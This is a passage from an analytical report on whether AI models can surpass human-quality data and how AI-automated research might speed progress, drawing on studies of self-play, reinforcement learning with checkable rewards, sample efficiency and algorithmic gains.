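Premise 4 is that a further jump needs superhuman data or a new method. This assumes that a model trained on human work can't do better than the best of that work.

In *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, Leandro von Werra argues that models are about as good as their data. He sees "no notable signs of generalization", since models do well on tasks they have trained on but are fragile on new ones. His main example is programming, where developers can draw on 28 million public code repositories, with over a billion recorded changes and 500 million merged proposals a year. Progress in mathematics came later, and von Werra credits most of it to better datasets. To build them, developers searched the web for university exercises and crawled some sites again to avoid missing anything. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math project collected up to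 a trillion tokens of mathematics, some of them machine-written.

Von Werra doubts that machine-written text can do as much for science as for mathematics. A proof consists of text, so a model can write more proofs and a computer can check them, but a chemistry paper only reports on something that happened in a laboratory.

The pattern is real, but it shows that models improve at a subject when they get more data on it, not that they can't surpass the people who wrote the data. Even if superhuman data would be enough to make a superhuman model, it might not be necessary. Von Werra himself mentions that no human dataset can demonstrate the skill of knowing when to admit ignorance. A person who writes example refusals doesn't know what a particular model knows. He suggests that reinforcement learning might teach this skill, because it rewards the model according to its own successes and failures.

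### The human-quality ceiling

Tom Davidson of Forethought defines the human-quality ceiling as the quality of the best data that developers could easily get from human experts or from things people have built. A good undergraduate's worked solution is below this ceiling, and a demonstration by a future superintelligence would be above it.

When a model is below the ceiling, developers can still get better data from existing sources. They can filter out bad pages, pay an expert to record a task, or copy the standard set by an existing product. The data industry has been moving toward these better sources. Scale AI, which used to rely on crowds of casual workers, now hires people with professional credentials. The start-up Mechanize turns real software into training tasks in which a model has to rebuild what human programmers have already built.

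Above the ceiling, a person or a model has to work out better demonstrations than any that exist, which takes thought and computing power. Davidson therefore expects a one-time slowdown in progress when data quality passes the ceiling, but not a stop. He adds that data in many areas has already been getting close to the ceiling. If progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

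### Averaging out mistakes

A model can surpass the people it learned from if their mistakes cancel out. Suppose three judges each decide a question correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1%, so the majority is right 78% of the time. With eleven such judges, the majority would be right 92% of the time.

A majority vote doesn't cancel mistakes that the judges share. Suppose a common misconception misleads every judge on a fifth of the questions, and each judge is right 87.5% of the time on the rest. Each judge is still right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of three is right only 77% of the time, and adding more judges can't raise that above 80%.

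A model trained on many people's choices learns something like a vote count. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether this could make a model better than everyone in its data. They trained small chess models on games from the website Lichess, written as plain text without the rules or the players' ratings. Each model was trained only on games by players rated below a set limit. The models limited to ratings of 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500, but the model limited to 1500 did not exceed that rating.

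The result depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how the software picks a move from the model's probabilities. At temperature *τ*, a move with probability *p* is chosen in proportion to *p*^(1/*τ*). Suppose 40% of players find the right move in a position and 20% choose a particular blunder. At a temperature of 1, the model plays the right move twice as often as the blunder, just as the players did. At 0.5 it does so four times as often, and close to zero it almost never plays the blunder.

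Zhang and colleagues prove that at a temperature of 1 a perfect imitator can't beat the best expert in its data, if each expert is equally likely to have supplied each example, because it performs at the experts' average. The models that beat their data did so at a temperature of 0.001. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points for the average move, but by more than 5 in some positions. That fits how weak players lose, by playing reasonably until they make one blunder. Different players make different blunders, so the most popular move, which a low temperature favors, is often sound.

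The 1500 model failed because its data contained less variety. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that more than random mistakes separates a 1500-rated player from a 2000-rated one. Players rated 1500 share the same gaps, which a vote can't fill. Zhang and colleagues stress that their result gives no evidence that a model can find solutions that no human expert could.

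They also prove that a model can do better overall than any of its teachers if each teacher knows one area and guesses elsewhere. Something like this must help language models, since no single person knows law, medicine and programming. But within each area, the model would still be no better than the specialist.

### Learning without human examples

In Go, a program passed the best players without any human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero taught itself:

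1. A neural network looks at the board, gives each move a probability and estimates who will win.
2. A search guided by the network runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, and usually finds a stronger move than the network's first choice.
3. The program plays a whole game against itself in this way, and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its first choices become more like the search's choices, and its estimates more like the actual results.

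The better network then makes the next search stronger. Starting from random moves, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. A larger AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days and won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same basic algorithm but had also learned from human games.

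A side experiment gives more direct evidence on whether human data limits a model. Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted those moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught network was beating it within a day of starting to train.

Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from search. With search, the final program had an Elo rating of 5,185. The network alone, playing its first choice, was rated 3,055, which was slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015 and well short of superhuman.

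Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo Zero* that the method was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". That is true of Go, which suits the method unusually well. A computer can simulate the game perfectly, and even a game of random moves has a winner, so the program gets useful feedback from the start. Language models get no such feedback from random text, so they need to start from human text, even if they can later go beyond it.

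### Checking is easier than solving

Finding two whole numbers greater than one that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but checking that 83 and 97 do takes one multiplication. Where checking answers is this much easier than finding them, developers can train a model on answers that no person supplied.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. AlphaProof trained on about 300,000 proof steps derived from human work. Software also translated mathematical problems into 80 million Lean statements, according to Nature Asia (2025). The system tried to prove statements like these, and Lean checked its attempts. When an attempt succeeded, training made the system more likely to take similar steps in future.

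In half of its attempts, AlphaProof tried to disprove the statement rather than prove it. This let it learn even when the software mistranslated a problem into a false statement, because a checked disproof is still valid mathematics. For a very hard problem, AlphaProof could also generate many variants and train on those before returning to the original.

Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a geometry program had solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a score equivalent to a silver medal. Many teenagers have scored higher, so the result was not superhuman. But the 80 million statements AlphaProof trained on came without proofs, so the quality of human proofs didn't limit what it could learn from them.

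People still wrote the original problems. Davidson thinks AI can write harder ones, because constructing a hard problem with a checkable answer is easier than solving it. For example, anyone can multiply two large primes and ask for the factors. Writing problems that teach something new is probably harder.

### Thinking longer, then training on the result

AlphaGo Zero used search to find better moves than its network first suggested, then trained the network on those moves. Developers can do something similar with a language model by letting it spend longer on a question, then training it to give the better answer immediately. Forethought expects AI to produce data of higher quality than human data partly in this way.

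Suppose a model answers a question correctly on 60% of independent attempts. The majority answer from 25 attempts will be right about 85% of the time. If training teaches the model to give that answer directly, the next round starts at about 85%. But if the model is right only 40% of the time and its other attempts all give the same wrong answer, the majority is right just 15% of the time, and training on it makes the model worse. Without an outside check, more thinking can reinforce a mistake as easily as fix it.

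A related danger is *model collapse*, in which models trained on the output of earlier models lose accuracy and variety. A phrase that appears once in every 10,000 sentences has a 37% chance of not appearing at all in 10,000 generated ones. If it is missing, a model trained only on those sentences has no example of it to learn from. Generated text can also be narrow. When Von Werra asked Claude for short stories about a historical event, three out of four were about the Lighthouse of Alexandria.

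The simplest possible model, an average, shows why it helps to keep the original data. The first generation estimates an average from *n* real measurements, with an error of variance *v*. It then generates *n* new numbers around that estimate, with the same spread as the real ones. If the second generation sees only those, it adds a fresh error of the same size to the first, and so does every later generation:

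variance after *t* generations = *t* × *v*

Now suppose that each generation adds its numbers to the pile and the next one learns from everything, including the real measurements. The new numbers are only 1/*t* of the data in generation *t*, so their error counts for less and less:

variance after *t* generations = *v* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*t*²)

After 100 generations, the variance is 100*v* in the first case and 1.63*v* in the second, where it can never exceed about 1.65*v*. Language models are far more complicated, but Forethought similarly reports that purely synthetic data often does worse than a mixture that includes some human data. Keeping the human data stops the decay, but raising quality above its starting point takes a check or a better way of thinking.

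### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Reasoning models, like AlphaGo Zero, learn from checked attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that these models do not outgrow their pretraining as AlphaGo Zero outgrew its first random moves.

They compared models before and after reinforcement learning and gave each model many attempts at every problem. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is:

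1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that succeeds only 2% of the time therefore has a 99.4% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. With that many attempts, the score mostly measures which problems a model can solve at all. The table gives the results for a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on hard mathematics problems it had not seen in training.

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
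|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the success rate on the first attempt but reduced the number of problems the model could solve at all. The same happened in programming and in problems with pictures. On a 30-problem mathematics contest, the original model eventually solved 23 problems, while a reinforcement-trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

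Yue and colleagues concluded that this training makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably but adds no new ones. They suggest that the human text that makes learning possible also limits it. Nearly every attempt that strays far from the model's usual reasoning is nonsense and fails, so training pushes the model back towards what it already does. By contrast, a small model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning solved more problems than the original, however many attempts the two were given. This supports von Werra, since the new ability came from better data.

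The first reply was that the original models had been guessing. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted a problem as solved only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By that standard, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat the original at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

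They also explain why rewarding only the answer can still improve the reasoning. Suppose half of a model's attempts use sound reasoning and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the other half use flawed reasoning and reach it 20% of the time. The average reward is 0.55, so sound attempts average 0.35 above that and flawed ones 0.35 below. Training therefore makes sound attempts more common, even though nobody has graded the reasoning.

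Guessing can't be the whole explanation, though. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the original model's answers to 25 school problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They saw the same pattern in programming problems, where a program has to pass a set of tests, which is nearly impossible by luck. Wen and colleagues relied on another language model to judge most of the reasoning, but they cite a different group whose trained model kept its lead on recent programming problems.

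A better reply is to find problems that a model fails every time and then teach it to solve them. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao et al., 2025) adapted a puzzle game about sorting robots into a new programming language, so that no model could have seen the solutions. A 4-billion-parameter model solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't help, because there were no successes to reward.

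Sun and colleagues then gave the model partial credit for each test its programs passed, and switched to strict marking once it had begun to succeed very occasionally. For about 450 steps, it still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Then its success rate rose sharply until it solved all of them. A new skill can therefore appear abruptly without any additional human solutions. But the models still did badly on tests of what Sun and colleagues call transformative generalisation, which require a different kind of solution from the ones the models had practised.

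### Why the studies disagree

Later work suggests both sides were observing something real. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that if a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, this suggests a success rate of about one in eight, which makes at least one success in 256 attempts practically certain. Further training on that problem can't improve the model's 256-attempt score on it, but does narrow the range of solutions the model tries. Most ordinary training is spent on problems like this. In their experiment, the last 15 of 20 passes through the problems raised first-attempt success only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while success within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

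Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems it had not yet solved, using a method that penalises wrong answers so that a model can learn from failures alone. On difficult tests, its score with 256 attempts per problem rose above the original model's. Even ordinary training made some previously unsolvable problems solvable, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

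*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Training on hard problems does the most to expand the range of problems a model can solve, but long training on them makes it forget how to solve easier ones. This forgetting can hide the gains in mathematics, where the model already knows a lot, but its range visibly grows in an unfamiliar subject, where it has little to forget.

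How hard the problems are for the model also matters. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports real gains only when pretraining has left room for improvement and the problems are slightly beyond what the model can already do. In *h1* (2025), researchers joined school problems into longer and longer chains, and the model trained on them beat the original even when each had 128 attempts. Training on the same kind of problems one at a time brought no such gain.

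The sceptics still have good evidence. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school problems that a small model got right only after training, and found that the original model could solve every one within 64 attempts. *LUMOS* (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning builds real ability in smaller models but mostly improves reliability at 32 billion parameters. This would matter a great deal for the largest models if the trend continued, but two or three model sizes are weak evidence of a trend. Studies of the models' internals also disagree. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that appear only during this training, while *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that the training changes a model's outputs but not how it represents arithmetic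 errors.

Whether an ability looks new or just more reliable also depends on how many attempts the test allows. Suppose a model would find a certain proof once in a million attempts. A test with 256 attempts would almost certainly miss this ability. If training raised the rate to one in a hundred, the same test would detect the ability 92% of the time, and it would look new. A test with a million attempts would probably have detected it before training, so the change would have looked like an improvement in reliability.

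If a pretrained model can very occasionally produce something better than any human example, its range extends beyond human quality. Training that only makes it more reliable could then still produce a superhuman model. Yue and colleagues' results would not rule this out, even if they held for every model.

### Proofs that no human had written

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the community that maintains Lean certified it as correct the next day. Nobody had proved the hypothesis before, so the training data could not have contained a human proof.

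Length can't have been the main obstacle for people, even though someone who wrote 100 lines a day would need about 465 years to write 17 million. Five days after the 17-million-line version, one of only 76,000 lines appeared, which the same person could write in about two years. This weakens the argument that each step was of ordinary human quality and the machine simply took more steps than a person could.

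Alpöge also guided the approach. He said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026), which implies that he was useful before that. Other results needed less human help. In October, OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and posted solutions or progress on 372 of them (Mowshowitz, *New Math from OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI soon withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts over a sign error.

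In December, Anthropic posted a paper signed by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from the mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal model produced the argument. It also reports that the argument is only five pages long, which makes it hard to attribute the result to stamina.

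Models can therefore produce work that is better than anything in the human record, at least in mathematics. They learned from a great deal of human mathematics, and proofs in Lean are ideal for reinforcement learning because a computer can check them exactly. But the public can't tell how much of the ability came from pretraining, reinforcement learning, or the computing power spent on each problem. Companies may also be training models on machine-written proofs that are better than any human ones. If so, von Werra would be right that superhuman data makes superhuman models, but the models would have made that data themselves.

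### Fields without a cheap check

Most methods for surpassing human data require a way to check whether an answer is right. For tasks with no automatic check, *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) proposes learning to reason from expert demonstrations. This covers more subjects but makes the quality of the experts important again.

The time it takes to check answers is part of the problem. A round of training with 1,000 problems and 16 attempts at each needs 16,000 checks. At one second per check, a hundred computers finish in under three minutes, but if each check is a week-long laboratory experiment, a hundred laboratories need about three years. Simulations can replace some experiments. Von Werra proposes that scientists record their failures and intermediate steps as well as their results. This would give models more human experience to learn from, but new ideas would still need checking.

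Human judges can take a model somewhat beyond the level of its human data, because people often recognise better work than they could produce themselves. Someone who can't write a good novel may still know which of two is better. But when both answers are beyond the judge's understanding, the judge may prefer the more persuasive one, and training will then reward persuasiveness. The outcome of a research direction or a government policy may take years to appear and have many causes, so for these choices developers still have little to train on except human examples and opinions.

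## Would another jump need a new way of learning?

Where nobody can check answers easily, developers have to rely on human examples, which are scarce for many skills. A program that could learn from as little practice as a person needs could still pick up those skills. According to the second half of premise 4, a new method that learns this efficiently is the only alternative to superhuman data.

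### How much more a model has to read

*Sample efficiency* is how little data a learner needs to acquire a skill. Language models are much less sample-efficient than people. Alibaba's Qwen3 trained on about 36 trillion tokens, or roughly 27 trillion words. Someone who heard or read 100,000 words every day, equivalent to about ten hours of non-stop speech, would reach 730 million words by the age of twenty. Few people take in that much, and Qwen3 trained on about 37,000 times as many words.

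The comparison isn't quite fair to either side, because people also learn from sight, touch and trying things out, while Qwen3 learned more languages and facts than any person knows. Evolution may also have given people a head start. Ilya Sutskever discusses this in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but with eyes that evolution has shaped over millions of years. Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them, and people still learn them from far fewer examples than models do. Sutskever concludes that people have a better way of learning, not just better starting knowledge.

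Making models bigger would close very little of the gap. According to the corrected Chinchilla formula, an infinitely large model would still need about a seventh as much text as an ordinary one to reach the same loss. The largest reduction in data that Kim and colleagues predicted from their ensembles was about fivefold.

The gap is smaller for a model that has finished training. GPT-3 could already follow a new pattern after a few examples, much as an adult picks up a new card game quickly because they have played many others. How much data it takes to make a capable model is therefore a separate question from how much more that model needs to learn a new job. The second question matters more for the next jump, since capable models already exist.

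### Will today's methods level off?

Sutskever told Patel that what AI companies are doing now will "go some distance and then peter out". He calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and the five years after it an age of scaling, and thinks the field now has to go back to research, this time with much bigger computers. He says a hundred times more scale would make a difference but would not transform everything.

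His main evidence is that models do much better on tests than in ordinary use. A model that does very well on hard programming tests may fix a bug but introduce a second one, then bring back the first when it fixes the second. He compares models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career.

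The opposing view is that developers don't need a better learner if they can train models on enough different tasks. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, agree with Sutskever that human data is reaching its limits, but they believe today's technology, with well-chosen algorithms, is a good enough foundation for superhuman systems. Tom Davidson of Forethought is less sure, because he thinks skills learned by reinforcement learning still carry over poorly to other tasks, so developers may have to build training data for almost every part of a job as varied as AI research.

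Recording people's work to train AI for each job would be laborious but not hopeless. Davidson calculates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. At 2,000 working hours a year and one hour per task, that is 600,000 examples. This might be enough for accounting. It would not work for a job that only thirty people in the world do, and the recordings would contain no examples of better-than-human work.

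AI progress did not level off in the year after Sutskever's interview. METR's estimates of the longest time horizon rose from about 5 hours to 27, and models proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. This is consistent with Sutskever's predictions that models would keep improving for a while and that a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. But those models still needed far more data than people do, so a jump in measured capability evidently doesn't require human-like learning. A better learner seems most necessary for a jump in skills that have few examples to learn from and no quick way to check the results, such as judging which research is worth doing.

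### What past gains were made of

Past progress offers some evidence about how much new methods contribute. Researchers usually measure an improvement by the computing power it saves. If a new method needs one unit of computing power to reach a result that used to take ten, its gain is tenfold.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* roughly estimates that better methods and data together now increase efficiency tenfold every year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model would be about a million times as efficient. Their designs don't look nearly different enough to explain a gain that large.

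One possible explanation is better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han trained small models with the public recipes and text collections of different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data brought a 12-fold gain and better model recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Multiplying the two gives a 44-fold gain, but the yearly rate they measured for both together compounds to only about 15-fold, so the improvements must overlap.

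Most of the collections Patel and Han tested were selections from the same crawl of the web. The gains from this kind of progress are therefore limited too, because developers who already choose pages well have less to gain from choosing better ones. They also warn that careful selection probably matters less for large models, which have room for mediocre text. They suspect that the main value of better designs was to make enormous training runs possible, a benefit that an experiment on small models can't detect.

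The other explanation is that some methods bring larger gains at larger scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed modern components from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computing power it then needed (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025). Most components had reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two.

They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the earlier standard design. An LSTM reads text in order and keeps a running summary, whereas a transformer can look back at any earlier token directly. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching a fairly high loss and 29 times as efficient at reaching a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the computing power of notable models in 2023:

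| Change | Gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Balancing model size and text as in Chinchilla | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All the other changes counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

(Because gains multiply, the shares are shares of the logarithm.)

The estimate of 352 is much less certain than it looks. The largest models in the experiment had 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation reaches about 100,000 times the compute of the biggest LSTM runs. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, and data could account for some of the difference between their total and an earlier estimate of 22,000. Epoch AI adds that models recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute. That improvement is hard to attribute to methods that help only at larger scale, but better data can explain it.

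The earlier estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which credited the transformer with only about 20% of the gains over nine years. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains how an analyst could underrate the transformer. If a method's advantage over the old one grows with computing power, and companies use more computing power each year, the advantage grows each year. On a graph, this looks like a stream of new ideas, even if there were none.

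The same progress can look exponential or non-existent depending on what it is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues consider a mixture-of-experts transformer, which uses only part of its network for each token. Its efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, only because developers train ever larger versions, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays twofold.

### A few large ideas or many small ones?

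Most of the gain in model design seems to have come from very few ideas. Beren Millidge takes a similar view of recent years in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). He names two changes with a massive impact: reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, and learning how to do mid-training, a stage of training on selected material after the main pretraining. He says both depend heavily on good datasets, and that better data has mattered far more than most of the smaller inventions. Improving data is closer to what Christiano calls an industry.

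If large gains need rare ideas, the past rate of progress is a poor guide to when the next such idea will arrive. Researchers may also fail to recognise it. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, a memory-saving technique from 2019. Researchers first tested it mainly on small models, where memory was rarely a problem, so its value became clear only later. Layer normalisation, by contrast, sped up training in both small and large models.

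Sutskever thinks researchers can show that an idea is good without the biggest computers. AlexNet ran on two graphics processors, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Patel replied that the transformer became the standard design only after people tested it at larger and larger scales. Both are right about the transformer, which suggests a small laboratory could already have published the next important method without anyone knowing how important it is.

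### A step or a faster trend?

Suppose capability rises with the logarithm of *effective* computing power, which is the actual computing power C multiplied by the efficiency gain *k*:

log(*k* × C) = log *k* + log C

If *k* is the same at every scale, the new method adds a fixed amount and progress then continues at the old rate. That is a step. But suppose the gain grows with scale, as *k* = (C/C₀)^g, where C₀ is the scale at which the new method draws level with the old one. Then:

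log(*k* × C) = (1 + g) × log C − g × log C₀

The slope is now 1 + g times as steep, so the method makes progress faster for as long as computing power keeps growing at the same rate. According to Forethought's notes on scale, the transformer's gain over the LSTM was about 6-fold at 10^15 arithmetic operations and 28-fold at 10^17. That makes g about one third, so switching to transformers would have made progress about a third faster.

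A company that adopts such a method late also gets a step. If its models are already ten times beyond C₀, the gain is about 2.2-fold on the first day, which equals six to seven months of ordinary growth when computing power grows 4.1-fold a year. Reasoning models also brought both a step and a faster trend, though the new trend was more than twice as steep as the old one.

### Candidates for a better learner

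The simplest candidate is *in-context learning*, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. A user puts examples, manuals or notes from earlier work into the prompt, and the model draws on them in its answer. Davidson considers this already much more sample-efficient than training a model from scratch, but still weak in important ways. Space is limited, since a prompt of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words, which the person who takes in 100,000 words a day would fill in about a week. Sinha and colleagues also found that mistakes left in the prompt can lead to more mistakes. Davidson thinks a model would need to store its internal "thoughts" instead of words to build up real expertise this way.

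In *continual learning*, a model's parameters keep changing after release. Sutskever imagines a company releasing something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Patel adds that copies in different jobs could pool what they had learned, which people can't do. The main technical problem is forgetting. Nguyen and colleagues saw it in reinforcement learning, and a model that learned at work every day would also be at risk of it.

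AlphaProof's practice on variants of a hard problem shows that learning on the job can work when software checks every attempt. An office job has no such checker, and the employer may object to an AI training on its data. Davidson points out that AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to do so.

Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, may be close to a product of this kind. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that the company had raised $7 billion and might soon show what it had built. Gilad (2026), in the Hebrew edition of Globes, wrote that the company aims to overcome the memory limits of existing models and adapt to each user in real time. The investment and the stated aim show that this kind of learning is no longer just an academic topic, though they are not evidence that the method works.

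*Self-distillation* trains a model to do alone what it can do with help. The model attempts a problem without help. The same model then receives the correct solution or some feedback and assigns a probability to every token of the attempt. Training moves the unaided model towards these better-informed probabilities. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a 5,000-token attempt a single score, whereas this method gives information about every token, so the model could learn more from each problem. A simpler version worked for Kim and colleagues, but their models were small and predicted web text rather than learning a job.

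The most ambitious proposal is to learn mainly from experience. Silver and Sutton want AI agents to act over months or years, not in short conversations, and to learn from the results. A health assistant, for example, could learn from changes in a user's sleep and resting heart rate instead of from an expert's opinion of its advice. The user would choose the goal, and a second network would combine the relevant measurements into a reward, which it would adjust when the user was dissatisfied. They argue that experts who judge advice in advance will mark down a strategy they don't yet appreciate, whereas results can show that it works. An agent also gets new kinds of experience as it improves, because it reaches situations that a weaker agent never did.

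But real results come slowly. A patient's health may take months to change, and it may change for many reasons besides the assistant's advice. Silver and Sutton suggest that the agent also learn a *world model*, which predicts what each action would lead to, and practise inside it. This has worked very well in games. EfficientZero, a 2021 program that Davidson cites as promising, reached roughly human scores on a standard set of Atari games after about two hours of play on each. So a machine can match human sample efficiency in at least one narrow area. But games have simple rules and a visible score, and a world model of a patient or a market would contain errors that the agent could learn to exploit.

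Silver has since left DeepMind to pursue the idea at a new company, Ineffable Intelligence. *Era of Experience* (2026) puts the company's first funding round at about a billion dollars.

This proposal also makes the choice in premise 4 less clear, because an agent that learns from its own results is using a method to produce data, which may be superhuman. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* argues that developers can pass a skill from one model to others through training examples. If so, a new method may be necessary only once for each kind of skill.

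### Would a new method carry over to other fields?

Developers would probably perfect a new method on programming and mathematics, where they can test it quickly. Davidson argues that expecting it to fail elsewhere, as trained models often do, confuses a trained network with the algorithm that trained it. The AlphaZero algorithm can learn either chess or Go, although a network it trains on chess can't play Go. The transformer was designed for language and now works for images and sound too. Humans evolved their ability to learn on the savanna, and can now use it to do string theory.

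The distinction is a good one, but the examples are all successes and leave out algorithms that never left their first field. AlphaZero is a mixed case. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that this family of methods mastered many games and simulations but did not extend to open-ended problems in the real world. The algorithm carried over from one board game to another because both have exact rules and a clear winner. So a new learning algorithm should transfer to any field that supplies the kind of feedback it needs, but many jobs supply little of it. Davidson sensibly proposes developing the method on code and mathematics, then testing whether it can learn World of Warcraft or specialised accounting software.

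A new method would also bring what he calls a *paradigm tax*. Today's models understand transformers because they learned from millions of posts, tutorials and pieces of code, not just the original paper. A method invented next month would have no such literature. People would also have to learn it from scratch, but they need fewer examples. AI systems that match human researchers on familiar techniques could therefore fall behind them on the new one. Researchers also continue to learn about a technique after it is found. Davidson notes that physicists understand general relativity far better now than Einstein did in 1917.

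Some evidence suggests that models can overcome this tax through practice. With an automatic check on every attempt, the small model that Sun and colleagues trained mastered puzzles in a programming language it could not have read about, but not puzzles that needed a different kind of solution. Learning to *use* a new technique may therefore take fairly little practice, while learning to improve on it could take much more. The tax would also be smallest for the methods in this section, since a model that learns well from a few examples doesn't need many tutorials.

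The tax is a reason to be cautious about expecting one jump to lead quickly to another. If AI systems do much of the research, then after a jump that comes from a new method, they would be working with a technique they know less well than the old one. They would still be more capable overall, but for a while they would be worse at finding the next improvement than we would expect from their scores.

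## Can AI that does AI research keep the jumps coming?

AI systems already do a sizeable share of the research behind their successors. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff at first wrote all their own code, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 used coding agents that wrote and edited whole files. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that by August 2026 Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind that estimate, so the exact share is doubtful, but rating errors alone are unlikely to explain such a steep rise. Mowshowitz quotes Todd's extrapolation of the company's figures, in which Claude leads the research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of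 it by the end of that year.

AI could do most of the research without making progress accelerate. That depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one.

### Three links in a loop

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three links:

1. A more capable model supplies more research labour, counting quality as well as quantity.
2. More labour adds up to more research effort, which also depends on the computing power available for experiments.
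3. More effort produces a more capable model, and the loop starts again.

The effects of the links multiply, so one weak link can hold back the whole loop. If AI did a thousand times as much thinking but every idea still waited months for a free computer, almost none of the gain would get past the second link.

Davidson asks whether this loop could produce an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI takes over all AI research and progress then accelerates until AI is far better than people at nearly everything, a level called *superintelligence*. Forecasters usually assume computing power stays fixed to isolate the loop's effect. Any acceleration must then come from better software, which here includes training methods, model designs and data.

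The quantity that decides the matter is called *r*. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. (The crude feedback model earlier in this report used the same letter for something else, though both have their threshold at one.) Suppose that software twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Research then goes twice as fast after each doubling of efficiency, but the next doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the last one did. So:

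time for next doubling / time for last doubling = 2^(1/*r*) / 2

At *r* = 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before, so if the first takes 12 months, the next two take 8.5 and 6. At *r* = 1, they all take 12 months. At *r* = 0.5, each takes twice as long as the one before, so progress keeps slowing even though AI is doing all the research.

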